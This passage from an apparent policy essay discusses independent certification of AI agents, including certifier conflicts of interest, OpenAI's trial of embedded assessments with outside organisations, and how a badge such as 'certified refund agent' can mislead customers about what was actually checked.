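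Regulators could inspect the certifiers, and certifiers could publish their methods and how often they refuse a certificate. An industry fund could pay certifiers and assign them at random, if companies agreed to contribute. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial that OpenAI has begun with four outside organisations. The trial's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These rules should help, but OpenAI still selected the assessors, much as Apple decides how strictly to review apps that earn it a commission.

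Even an honest certificate can mislead people who see only the badge. A customer may take "certified refund agent" to mean that the agent decides refunds fairly, when the certifier checked only that it can't pay out more than £5,000 an hour. That cap protects the shop's money but doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent has wrongly refused.
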